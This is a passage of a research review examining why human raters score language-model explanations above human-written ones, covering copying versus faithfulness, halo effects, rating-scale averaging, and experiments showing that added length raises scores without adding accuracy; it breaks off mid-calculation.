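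Researchers who study automatic summaries call this problem the trade-off between abstractiveness (the opposite of extractiveness) and faithfulness. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) asked crowdworkers to judge the faithfulness of sentences from several models, leaving out any sentence copied whole. After one model, BERTSUM, was trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, its summaries were fairly extractive. Only 39% of their three-word sequences were new, and raters called the sentences faithful in 95% of judgements. After it was trained on BBC articles, whose summaries are much more abstractive, 98% of the sequences were new, and raters called the sentences faithful in only 61% of judgements.

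The two collections differ in more than copying, though. Maynez and colleagues found that nearly 77% of the human-written BBC summaries contain material that the articles don't support, so a model trained on them learns to add such material. Among the models trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, more copying didn't always go with higher faithfulness scores. An older model copied far more than BERTSUM, with only 13% new sequences, but its sentences scored only 70% for faithfulness.

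A summary can be false even when all its words come from the source. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, a model's summary gave the birth date of the world's oldest person, March 5, 1898, as the date of her death.

*Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) made a cleaner comparison. The researchers sorted the training examples in each of two collections into four groups by how much the human-written summary copied, then trained the same model separately on each group. On a collection of news headlines, coverage (the share of words taken from the source) rose from 50% for the version that copied least to 87% for the version that copied most, and faithfulness rose from 72% to 89%. On a collection of how-to articles, coverage rose from 81% to 90% and faithfulness from 68% to 91%. These figures are good evidence that more copying goes with fewer errors when the model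 and the type of text stay the same.

One extra point of coverage came with about half a point more faithfulness for the headlines, but more than two and a half points more for the how-to articles. These slopes differ too much to predict how much copying would help in another setting, so we can't use them to estimate how ChatGPT's slightly lower novel-bigram rate affected its ratings in the emotion study.

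Ladhak and colleagues also proposed a fairer way to compare systems, which they call "effective faithfulness". They used the four versions of the model to estimate how faithful a system should be at a given level of copying, and gave credit only for faithfulness above that estimate. By this standard, two published methods for making summaries more faithful owed most of their gains to copying. Researchers could compare rationales in a similar way by matching ChatGPT's texts with human ones that reuse as much of the post and checking whether ChatGPT's still score higher.

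The trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness is not fixed. From four outputs for each headline, Ladhak and colleagues picked the most abstractive one that raters had found faithful. Faithfulness reached 98% with coverage of 64%, compared with 83% and 76% for the ordinary model. Using the raters' verdicts to choose outputs largely guarantees a high faithfulness score, but the result shows that an accurate and less extractive version usually existed. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization (2023)* reports a method that raised faithfulness on BBC articles by 30% in relative terms while lowering abstractiveness by only 7%.

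The link between abstractiveness and faithfulness may have disappeared in stronger models. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 for small models that predate large language models, −0.14 for open models, and 0.05 for proprietary models, which is not statistically different from zero. The proprietary group included GPT-3.5-turbo, the model in the emotion study. This is only moderate evidence against copying as the explanation for ChatGPT's lead, because the three proprietary models all averaged between 96% and 98% on faithfulness, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary so little. The result also may not carry over from summarising, which is mostly reporting, to explaining an emotional judgement, which requires more interpretation.

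Models still copy more than people do in some tasks. *Not too long do read (2025)* compares very short summaries of scientific papers and finds that human writers used more new phrasing than every language model tested. Developers also still accept less original wording in exchange for better faithfulness, as in *BLooP (2026)*, which describes a method that makes models copy more from the source.

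However, copying is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's lead on usefulness. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had crowdworkers rate answers to 480 questions, ranging from lists of quoted passages to free rewriting with added information. The crowdworkers found answers more useful as they moved away from the sources' wording. On two of the four sets of questions, paraphrasing the quotes barely helped, and the gain came only when the model could drop irrelevant details and draw conclusions. If raters of rationales behave the same way, more copying should raise factuality scores and lower usefulness scores, so something besides copying must have helped ChatGPT lead on both.

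A researcher could test whether copying affects factuality scores by replacing an interpretation in an explanation with a sentence that restates the post, then checking whether the score rises. A second test would reword that sentence so that it makes the same claims but no longer resembles the post. The score should stay the same if restatements score well because they are true, and fall if raters reward phrases they recognise.

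### First impressions and the cost of checking

Length could also trigger a halo effect. If a rationale is detailed enough to look like the work of someone who studied the post closely, raters may assume that it is accurate, complete and useful before they check any of it. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters "subconsciously form an opinion" from first impressions, and they found signs of this effect in their own ratings.

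An impression can influence a rating more when the rater does less checking, and factuality takes more work to check than most qualities. A rater can see at a glance that a model has refused to answer, but has to look things up to find a factual error. In the ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected, agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect.

Raters can check copied text faster. Worledge and colleagues timed their raters as they decided whether cited passages supported a sentence. Rewording direct quotes without adding or removing information increased the time by over 40%, and the most abstractive answers took up to three times as long to check as the quoted ones.

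It isn't obvious which writer benefits when claims are hard to check. A rater who can't quickly confirm an interpretation may let it pass, which helps texts with ambitious claims, or may mark it down, which helps texts that restate the post. Denials, which are common in rationales for low ratings, are harder to check than restated sentences, because a rater has to read the whole post to confirm that something is absent but needs only one match to confirm a restatement. This gives some support to the researchers' hunch about low ratings, although the posts were short enough that even a full check didn't take long.

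Incomplete checking can also cancel the penalty for length. Suppose again that each claim is right 90% of the time. If raters catch every error in a one-claim rationale, it passes 90% of the time. If they catch only three in ten errors in a three-claim rationale, each claim appears sound 97% of the time and the whole rationale passes 91% of the time. The longer rationale scores slightly higher even though it is much more likely to contain an error. However, three in ten is a very low detection rate for a short post, and at five in ten the longer rationale would pass only 86% of the time.

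Lee and colleagues found that crowdworkers struggle to check facts without help. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.28 when they saw only highlighted passages from the source. It rose to 0.55 when they also saw a language model's verdict, and to 0.63 when they saw its reasoning too. Agreement may have risen because the help made errors easier to find, or because the raters followed the same hint. They overruled 19% of the errors the model had flagged, so they weren't accepting its verdicts blindly.

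A halo effect should raise several scores together, so ChatGPT's lack of a lead on relevance and justification is some evidence against a strong halo effect. If raters have to point to the sentence in the post that supports each claim, a halo effect should shrink, but an advantage that comes from omissions should remain.

### What the average leaves out

Before any of these effects appear in a published score, researchers convert the raters' answers into numbers. The answers have an order, but raters never said that a minor error is exactly halfway between an accurate rationale and a seriously wrong one.

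The choice can decide who wins. Suppose that two writers each receive ten judgements.

| Writer | Yes | Minor error | No | Average if a minor error is 0.5 | Average if a minor error is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Writer A ranks first with the usual spacing, but someone who thinks that leaving out a small detail should lower the score by only a fifth of a point would rank B first. B ranks first whenever an explanation with a small omission scores above 0.57. Both spacings keep the answers in the same order. The average also doesn't show that A is seriously wrong four times as often as B, which is the most important difference between them.

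A reversal like this requires one writer to have more "yes" answers and also more "no" answers. If *y* is the share of "yes", *n* the share of "no" and *v* the value of a minor error, the average is

*y* + *v*(1 − *y* − *n*)

A writer with more "yes" answers and fewer "no" answers than a rival scores higher for any *v* between 0 and 1.

The published averages narrow down which situation applies to ChatGPT and the students, but don't settle it. ChatGPT's average of 0.84 means that its share of "yes" answers exceeded its share of "no" answers by 0.68. For the students, the difference was 0.46. For every combination of answers that fits these figures, ChatGPT stays ahead if a minor error is worth between about 0.16 and 0.70, so its lead doesn't depend on setting that value at exactly one half. The lead could still vanish under the strict rule, where a minor error is worth 0, or under a lenient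 one that barely penalises omissions. Either outcome would need an unusual pattern of answers, and the released ratings would show whether it occurred.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, examine when averaged ratings reflect what raters prefer. One condition is that the steps on the rating scale are equally spaced. In a survey they cite, 31 of 38 papers with Likert-style scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of the papers gave a reason.

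Even when a scale's steps are equally spaced, average ratings can put two writers in the wrong order, because a scale with few steps hides differences within each step. This can happen if a rater judges quality precisely from 0 to 5 but has to round up to a whole number. If all of one writer's texts deserve 3.0, they get 3. If half of a rival's texts deserve 2.1 and half deserve 3.1, they get 3 and 4. The rival's average rating is then 3.5 against the first writer's 3, although the rival's true average is 2.6 against 3.0. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such reversals can happen only when the true difference is less than one step. ChatGPT's lead on factuality was about a fifth of a step, well within the range where rounding could matter.

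Averaging across people also requires that they agree on what deserves the highest and lowest scores. Otherwise a harsh rater and a generous one can give the same text different scores without disagreeing about it. In the emotion study, rationales were distributed randomly, so this should add noise without favouring either side. Averages also let many good texts offset a rare, very bad one, while a person choosing between two writers might reject the one who occasionally invents something harmful.

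Ethayarajh and Jurafsky then found that the largest model's lead over human writers depended on how they asked people to judge the stories. Ninety crowdworkers read five stories from each of four sizes of GPT-3 and five by human writers, without knowing which were which. When they rated single stories from 1 to 5, the largest model beat the human writers by 0.39 points. When they estimated the chance that one source was the better writer overall, the human writers came out at 54%, which is not significantly different from 50%.

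The story ratings parallel the ratings of rationales, but the evidence is fairly thin. The model's lead was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers treat it as a probable mistake because earlier work had found that people couldn't tell the largest model's stories from human ones. But people who can't identify the author may still like one set of stories better.

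## Other comparisons of model and human explanations

Raters have also preferred model explanations to human ones on several tasks outside the emotion study. How much they prefer them, and sometimes whether they do, depends heavily on who wrote the human explanations. Model explanations most often score higher on how informative or persuasive they seem. They less often score higher on factuality, which does not always mean what it meant in the emotion study.

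### One model against three sets of human writers

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared explanations by GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, with three published collections of human explanations. Two of these, CoS-E and ECQA, explain answers to the same multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Many CoS-E explanations are ungrammatical. ECQA was meant to improve on them, and its annotators were asked to explain why the right answer was right and why each of the others was wrong. The third collection, e-SNLI, explains why the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

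The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answer to each item and between 8 and 24 example explanations to imitate. Three crowdworkers then compared its explanation with the human one, for 250 items per collection. At first the examples came from the human collections. The researchers then wrote their own examples and repeated the test. Finally, GPT-3 wrote five explanations per item, and a second model, trained on crowdworkers' judgements, picked the best. The table gives the percentage of choices for GPT-3, then the percentage for the human text. The remaining choices were ties.

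| Human text | Examples from the collection | Examples by the researchers | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 to 20.3 | 78.9 to 7.2 | 93.5 to 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 to 52.7 | 45.7 to 44.5 | 70.1 to 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 to 63.6 | 40.7 to 49.6 | 43.2 to 49.9 |

The middle column shows how much the human baseline matters. Raters compared the same GPT-3 explanations with human ones from CoS-E and ECQA, and GPT-3's lead fell from 72 percentage points against CoS-E to 1 against ECQA. A weak human baseline can therefore give a model a large lead even when length plays no part. One CoS-E explanation, for a question about the result of applying for a job, was "being employed applying for job", which almost any complete sentence would beat.

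GPT-3's performance also depended on who wrote the examples it was given. On the ECQA questions, raters preferred the explanations it wrote after seeing the researchers' examples to those it wrote after seeing ECQA's, by 74.7% to 15.9%. So the study was partly comparing researchers with paid annotators, because GPT-3 applied the researchers' way of explaining to new questions. The study didn't show raters any explanations by the researchers themselves, which might have scored higher than both GPT-3's and the annotators'.

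### Factual, grammatical and not very informative

When crowdworkers scored the explanations one at a time, they used scales from −1 to 1. These are their average scores for four of the seven qualities, with GPT-3 using the researchers' examples.

| Text | Factuality | Grammar | New information | Acceptable overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, everyday questions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
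| ECQA | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, sentence pairs | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| e-SNLI | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

GPT-3's explanations scored highest on factuality for the everyday questions, as ChatGPT's did for the emotion posts. But raters in the GPT-3 comparison judged whether each explanation was generally true before they saw the question, so their scores measure truth about the world rather than agreement with a text. They could also answer that they needed more information, and 119 of the 250 CoS-E explanations received no factuality score.

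GPT-3's explanations were factual partly because they said so little. Its explanation for the job question begins "Applying for a job can result in being employed", which just restates the question with the answer filled in. The researchers had supplied the correct answer, so a sentence like this could hardly be false, and the same is true of restating a post. ECQA's annotators risked more errors because they offered much more new information.

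GPT-3 did better in the comparisons where fewer of the human explanations were grammatical. It won easily against CoS-E, where raters judged only about a third of the explanations grammatical, tied with ECQA, where the share was a little over half, and lost to e-SNLI, where nearly all were grammatical. Three collections are too few to establish a pattern, and the loss to e-SNLI may also reflect GPT-3's poor performance on the sentence-pair task, where it got 46% of labels correct and guessing would get 33%. Raters in the head-to-head comparison were also told to ignore minor mistakes in grammar and spelling. But severe mistakes could still have affected their choices, because they make an explanation hard to follow, and some of the CoS-E texts were barely sentences.

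Across all the explanations, overall acceptability had a correlation of 0.31 with grammar and only 0.17 with factuality. This may not mean that raters care more about polish than truth. They judged factuality without seeing the question and acceptability with it, so a true statement that explained nothing would score well on factuality and badly on acceptability. Most of the explanations were also broadly true, and a correlation tends to be weaker when scores vary little. Raters also often disagreed, which weakens any correlation.

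A second result also supports the suspicion. When the researchers asked GPT-3 to answer the everyday questions itself, it got about half of them right. Its explanations for the questions it got wrong scored lower on factuality than the others (0.7 against 0.9), but both groups scored 0.5 for acceptability, the raters' overall verdict. The less factual group did contain more new information, which may have made up for its lower factuality.

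### Wins without extra length

Raters can prefer a GPT-3 explanation that is much shorter than the human-written one. For the job question, two of the three raters preferred GPT-3's 14-word explanation to ECQA's 25-word one. For one of the sentence pairs, two of three preferred GPT-3's 9-word explanation to an annotator's 25-word one. The researchers picked these examples to show cases where raters preferred GPT-3, so they aren't evidence about average length.

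Raters marked ECQA explanations down for giving too much information. The study's design probably contributed: raters never saw the wrong answer options, so an annotator's reasons for rejecting each one must have seemed irrelevant. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the comparison against ECQA.

The best-of-five results are harder to interpret. For 156 of the everyday questions, the second model picked something other than GPT-3's default explanation. On these questions, the average score for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7, while grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8 and factuality from 0.8 to 0.7. GPT-3's share of preferences against ECQA rose from 45.7% to 70.1%. Raters seem to have accepted slightly worse grammar and a few more factual errors in return for more new information, which counts against the idea that they prefer explanations for their polish alone.

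The new information may have made length a confound again, though. The paper prints four randomly selected pairs, each containing the chosen explanation and GPT-3's most probable one. The chosen explanation is longer in all four, at 19 words to 18, 23 to 20, 33 to 16, and 38 to 24. Four pairs are weak evidence, but adding information takes words, so the chosen explanations are very likely longer on average. Raters also agreed very little in the best-of-five comparison with ECQA, with an alpha of 0.05.

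### A newer model with facts to draw on

In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) gave a newer model, GPT-3.5, the same task as the ECQA annotators: support the right answer and reject the others. They also gave the model a few facts about each answer option from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, while the ECQA annotators had to come up with their own.

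Raters preferred the model's rationale 67.2% of the time and the annotator's 37.8% of the time. These figures add up to 105%, so either raters could sometimes choose both or one figure is wrong. The model's lead is too large for this to matter much. Raters could see all the answer options this time, which should have helped the ECQA explanations compared with the earlier study, but the model still did better than GPT-3 had. The researchers attribute this improvement to the retrieved facts and the rejections of wrong answers, but acknowledge that some of it may come from using a newer model.

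The paper's abstract lists factuality among the qualities on which raters preferred the model, but the detailed results don't show this. On seven-point scales, the model's rationales scored higher than the annotators' for new information, sufficiency and how convincingly they rejected the other options. Factuality scores were "comparable", and raters found the model's rationales more redundant. The abstract may refer to a correlation, since raters who chose the model's rationale also tended to give it a high factuality score, though not necessarily a higher one than the annotator's.

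In one of the printed examples, the question is what a bean bag chair should sit on. The annotator argues for the floor in 34 words, dismissing "anything else from the other options". The model's 53-word rationale makes the same point about the floor twice, but it also names each rejected option and includes the concession that a bean bag chair could be in a den or a family room. Some of the extra length is therefore repetition and some is the argument that the task called for, but a word count would not distinguish the two.

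The ratings themselves are shaky. Alpha for factuality was 0.07 for the model's rationales and 0.05 for the annotators', barely above chance.

In a second study, crowdworkers scored model rationales alone, for the everyday questions and for a set of elementary science questions. Acceptability averaged 5.8 and 5.9 out of 7. Its correlation with factuality was 0.65 for the everyday questions and 0.73 for the science questions, far above the 0.17 in the GPT-3 study. Yet alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was only 0.02 and 0.03 for factuality. If raters were responding to the same errors in the texts, they should have agreed about which rationales were factual. Instead, each rater's factuality scores were closely related to that rater's own acceptability scores and had little relation to other raters' scores. A halo effect could produce this pattern, but so could some raters habitually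 giving high marks for everything and others low marks, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two.

On the everyday questions, raters noticed the model's redundancy, but it did little to make its rationales less acceptable. Scores for conciseness and acceptability were almost uncorrelated (0.09), whereas the correlation should have been negative if raters were rewarding wordiness. On the science questions it was 0.60, so more concise rationales tended to be more acceptable.

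Both crowdworker studies included only rationales for correct answers. Mishra and colleagues dropped that restriction in a third study, with 22 employees of an industrial research lab. These participants answered 15 questions, saw a model's answer and rationale after each, and rated the rationale from 1 (misleading) to 7 (helpful). Some saw answers from a model that was right 66% of the time, and others from one that was right 90% of the time. Their average ratings were 5.9 and 6.3 respectively when they agreed with the answer, and 2.2 and 3.1 when they disagreed. Ratings depended heavily on whether readers accepted the answer. A study that keeps only correct answers, as the emotion study roughly did, therefore shows the model's explanations at their best.

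### More persuasive but no sounder

*LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses ChatGPT's explanations to help judge whether a social media rumour is true and whether each reply supports or denies it. To check these explanations, six raters scored them from 1 to 5, along with explanations written by people whom the researchers describe as experts. The scored explanations covered ten claims and a sample of replies.

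| Quality | ChatGPT | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 3.76 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.35 | 4.36 |
| Soundness | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Informativeness | 4.13 | 3.81 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.12 | 3.67 |

As in the emotion study's usefulness ratings, the longer model text seemed more informative. Bad grammar in the human explanations can't be the reason, because the two sets were equally readable. Raters scored ChatGPT's explanations 0.45 higher on persuasiveness but almost the same on soundness. Extra detail could make an explanation more convincing whether or not it is relevant to the conclusion.

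The researchers suggest instead that the model picks up contextual details more precisely than people do, in which case its higher ratings would be justified. But elsewhere in the paper they analyse an error in which ChatGPT's explanations treated replies that only asked for evidence as support for a false rumour. The ratings also cover only ten claims, and the paper gives neither a significance test nor a measure of agreement for them.

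### When the human text is strong and the model is often wrong

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), programmers mostly preferred human answers to ChatGPT's. The researchers put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, as in the emotion study. They compared its replies with the accepted answers, which the people asking had marked as solving their problems. These are full answers, often with code, rather than rationales for an answer already given, but many explain why something works or fails.

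The researchers spent about 216 hours labelling ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. Nearly half of the wordy answers repeated something from the question or from elsewhere in the answer. Zhan and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's high scores to the same kind of repetition. On average, though, ChatGPT's answers were only about 25% longer than the human ones (266 tokens compared with 214). There is no comparable error rate for the human answers, because the researchers used the accepted answers as one of their standards for correctness and did not label them the same way.

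Twelve programmers, mostly students, then compared pairs of human and ChatGPT answers without being told which was which. They could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Overall, they favoured the human answers for correctness and quality. They still preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and overlooked its misinformation 39% of the time. When asked why they had preferred answers that turned out to be wrong, participants mentioned that the answers were comprehensive and well written.

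So ChatGPT lost here but won in the emotion study, although it tended to restate in both. Several differences could explain this. The human answers here had already solved someone's problem, while ChatGPT got five of the eight questions in the programmers' test wrong. The emotion study, by contrast, left out the items that ChatGPT got badly wrong. The programmers could also test a claim by running the code, but nobody can test an interpretation of someone's feelings that way. Wordiness and restatement evidently aren't enough to win under these conditions, although the interviews suggest that thoroughness and good writing did keep readers from noticing that some answers were wrong.

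### Comparisons from 2026

More recent studies also suggest that the result can depend on which humans the model is compared with. *Flawed but Memorable* (Bernstein and Sibia, 2026) reviews research on explanations for programming students and cites two studies in which students rated model explanations of code as more accurate and easier to understand than those of fellow students. Comparisons with teaching staff gave more mixed results. A GPT-3.5 teaching assistant was as accurate as human assistants on general questions and gave clearer answers, but it was less reliable on questions about particular assignments, where the human assistants knew what the course expected.

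The same ratings can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a model is compared with all human notes together or with individual writers. On the social network X, volunteers write and rate Community Notes, which are short corrections or additions to misleading posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 18.0% of human notes earned the status "helpful", compared with 13.1% of notes by a language model. But the model's rate was higher than that of 84.7% of the human writers, and of 78.4% of those who had written at least 30 notes. The overall human rate is higher than the model's because a successful minority of writers pulls it up.

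The model's notes were also less likely than human notes to be given the status "not helpful" (1.1% against 4.1%). However, they arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, and the platform's scoring system penalises notes with few ratings. This probably lowered the model's "helpful" rate, and may also have kept some bad notes from being rejected.

Community Notes are becoming less suitable for comparing model and human explanations. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with an 86% increase in helpful notes, but most of these appeared on posts that had no proposed human note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that since February 2026, X's own model Grok has drafted some notes that contributors then improve through ratings and suggestions. These notes are hard to classify as either model-written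 or human-written.

In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), humans and a model explained how an unusual outcome could follow from a pictured scene. On a specificity scale from 1 to 5, human explanations averaged 2.29 and model explanations 3.46. The researchers also deliberately mixed authorship by having GPT-4o revise the human explanations, which raised their average to 3.63, slightly above the model's own. The annotators' ideas were evidently good enough to support a specific explanation, but they had left out the detail. However, GPT-4o presumably added content as well as improving the prose, because the researchers had asked it to make the reasoning clearer and more specific. A more specific explanation also isn't necessarily more accurate.

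Longer explanations also tend to get higher ratings when models write all the texts. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.46 between the word count of explanations for a system's recommendations and the ratings people gave them. No human writers took part, so a weak human baseline can't explain the correlation. In the version people rated highest, the statements about the user's preferences and how the system worked could not have been factually correct. This shows that people can rate a false explanation highly when they have no way to check it, but not that they prefer false explanations, since the top four versions scored nearly the same.

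### Length, content, polish and effort

GPT-3 sometimes won with shorter texts, so a model doesn't need extra length to win. Nor does it need the human text to be ungrammatical, since ChatGPT's explanations seemed more informative than equally readable ones by experts. But in each comparison, raters judge the whole text at once, and the model's text may be longer, say more, read more smoothly and answer more of the question.

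The effort that researchers ask of annotators is especially hard to separate from the other factors because it affects all of them. If annotators work as quickly as the students in the emotion study did, more time or better pay might eliminate the model's advantage. Wiegreffe and colleagues came closest to testing this when they replaced the annotators' examples with their own more careful ones. GPT-3's explanations improved a good deal, although it isn't clear whether this was due to the new examples' length, content or grammar.

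Comparing only rationales of equal length would not solve the problem. If annotators usually write one sentence and the model usually writes three, the matched pairs will compare the annotators' most thorough work with the model's briefest. Annotators may also write more when an item is difficult or the post contains more to discuss, in which case the matched pairs would differ from the rest in more than length.

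A fairer comparison would set one length for human and model explanations in advance and pay annotators enough to reach it. None of the four main comparisons, by Wiegreffe, Mishra, Yang, Kabir and their colleagues, did this. The human and model texts would still differ in content and polish, so to isolate the effect of length, researchers have to lengthen or shorten a single text without changing what it says about the question.

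## Experiments that change the wording

If researchers rewrite a text and randomly assign each rater a version, a consistent difference in scores must come from the rewriting. The experiments below used peer reviews, quiz answers, legal documents and chatbot responses, not rationales for emotion ratings, and most changed some of the content along with the wording. They are still the best evidence on whether length or tone can raise a score.

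### Padding a text without adding to it

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested how wordiness affects ratings of scientific peer reviews. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and padded them by hand from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated the review's summary in later sections, turned headings into introductory sentences, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and pasted in the paper's abstract. Then 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference each rated one review, either original or padded.

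Padding the reviews raised their average score from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale. Raters also scored their agreement with four statements about the review from −2 to 2. Agreement rose by 0.83 for covering everything required, 0.37 for being constructive, 0.31 for supporting its judgements, and 0.25 for showing an adequate understanding of the paper.

The rise in coverage scores may be partly fair, since a summary box that contains the paper's abstract does look more complete. But the raters, who all worked in the field, also gave higher scores for support of criticisms and understanding of the paper, even though repeating a summary doesn't support a criticism any better and copying an abstract doesn't show understanding.

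Padding alone could plausibly produce a good part of ChatGPT's leads over the students in the emotion study. Padding raised ratings by 21% of the scale's range for coverage and by 6% to 9% for the other three statements. ChatGPT's leads were 11% of the range for factuality, which was partly a question about coverage, and 13% for usefulness. However, the padded reviews were nearly three times as long as the originals, while ChatGPT's rationales were about twice as long as the students'. People are also more likely to skim a 755-word review than a rationale they can read in seconds.

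Raters are less easily misled by padding when they can compare a padded text with an equally long one that contains more information. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) started with short human descriptions of photographs, such as "There are three girls playing a video game together." GPT-4o-mini lengthened each description in two ways, by using more words for the same content ("a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity of playing") and by adding details from other people's descriptions, such as the make of the games console. When the two versions were equally long, 30 participants clearly preferred the one with more detail.

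This comparison holds length constant, so it shows that people value information but not that they ignore padding. The participants could also check every detail against the photograph. In both the peer-review trial and the emotion study, raters scored one text at a time, with no better version to compare it with.

Kapur and colleagues also found one reason people might treat length as a sign of substance. Among the original human descriptions, longer ones tended to be more specific, though the relationship was weak. Length and specificity were unrelated in the descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote directly from the photographs. A reader who has learned from human writing that longer texts contain more could therefore be misled by a long text from a model.

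AI raters can have the same weakness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) expanded 50 answers without adding facts, and three of the AI judges tended to prefer the expanded versions.

### Longer explanations of the same answer

Padding explanations by hand is slow, so researchers more often ask a model for longer and shorter versions. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this with explanations of quiz answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

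There were nine kinds of explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty. The researchers set no length limit for the long explanations and told the model to use as few words as possible for the short ones. The shortest consisted only of a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". With GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The researchers repeated the experiment with PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and about 60 people took part each time.

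Participants were more confident in an answer with a long explanation than with a short one, and more confident with a short explanation than with the phrase alone. The Bayes factors for these differences were 25 and more than 100. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the results are if a difference exists than if it doesn't, and values above 10 count as strong evidence. It doesn't measure the size of the difference.

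The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that someone is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the phrase alone, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 means the results were about four times more likely if there was no real difference than if there was one. The researchers varied the phrase regardless of whether the answer was right, so people who saw only the phrase had to rely on their own knowledge, and those who read long explanations did no better.

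Confidence in an answer differs from a factuality rating, though, because a bad explanation can accompany a correct answer. One of the study's questions asks what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the answer is their velocity. The short, confident explanation says that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is false. The long, confident one correctly says that the carts end up with the same velocity because they stick together. Shortening the explanation changed its argument, so a reader would have had good reason to trust the long version more, and a rater should have scored it higher for factuality.

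The participants also knew little about many of the topics. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they were right only 33% of the time. People who can't judge an argument rely mostly on its length and tone. Raters in the emotion study could check each rationale against the post, so length probably influenced them less.

Longer texts usually make more claims, and readers may respond more to the claims than to the length. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), how far people changed their minds was more closely associated with the number of checkable claims in a conversation than with the number of words. The total number of claims was also a better predictor than the number of accurate ones. Persuasion is a different outcome from a factuality score, but the result suggests that readers who seem to favor wordiness may be responding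 to the number of claims. If so, a long text that makes a single point should do no better than a short one.

### Long and wrong against short and right

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested whether raters would prefer a long answer with errors to a short one without any. The researchers had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answers to 40 general questions, varying the length, factual errors and language errors. They then corrected by hand any answers that didn't match the intended kind. A group of 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the researchers call experts, compared a sample of 200 pairs. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which start at 1000.

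| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

In the crowdworkers' ratings, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points, while adding three major errors to a long answer lowered its score by only 66. Some of these errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

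The preference was modest, however. A lead of 55 Elo points means that the long answers with major errors would win about 58% of comparisons with the short correct ones. The experts ranked the short correct answers well ahead. They also penalized brevity, by 133 points for a correct answer, but they penalized major errors twice as much.

Wu and Aji note that level of detail was one of the criteria for a good answer, so raters who preferred longer answers were partly doing what the researchers had asked. That can't explain the results of a second round, in which raters judged accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowdworkers' choices gave long correct answers a rating of 1056 and short correct answers 963, although neither contained errors. Long answers with about three minor errors scored 1036, also well above short correct answers.

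This is the most direct evidence that a longer text can get a higher factuality score than a more accurate one. But the minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, which raters would have had to look up, and the questions asked raters whether the answers were true of the world, not whether they agreed with a text. The long answers also contained more correct information than the short ones, so a rater who takes "accurate" to mean "gets a lot right" might prefer them.

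Length can also affect specialists' judgement of work in their own field. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was almost always longer, so the researchers ran a follow-up with 12 of the attorneys. They kept the best documents unchanged and had the model write the weaker ones again, making each longer than the best one by about as many words as it had been shorter. Across 300 comparisons, the attorneys' preference for the best document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

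We can estimate how much of the original preference was due to length if we assume that quality and length each add a fixed number of percentage points, *q* and *l*, to an even 50%. In the first round both favoured the best document, and in the second, length counted against it:

50 + *q* + *l* = 70.3

50 + *q* − *l* = 43.7

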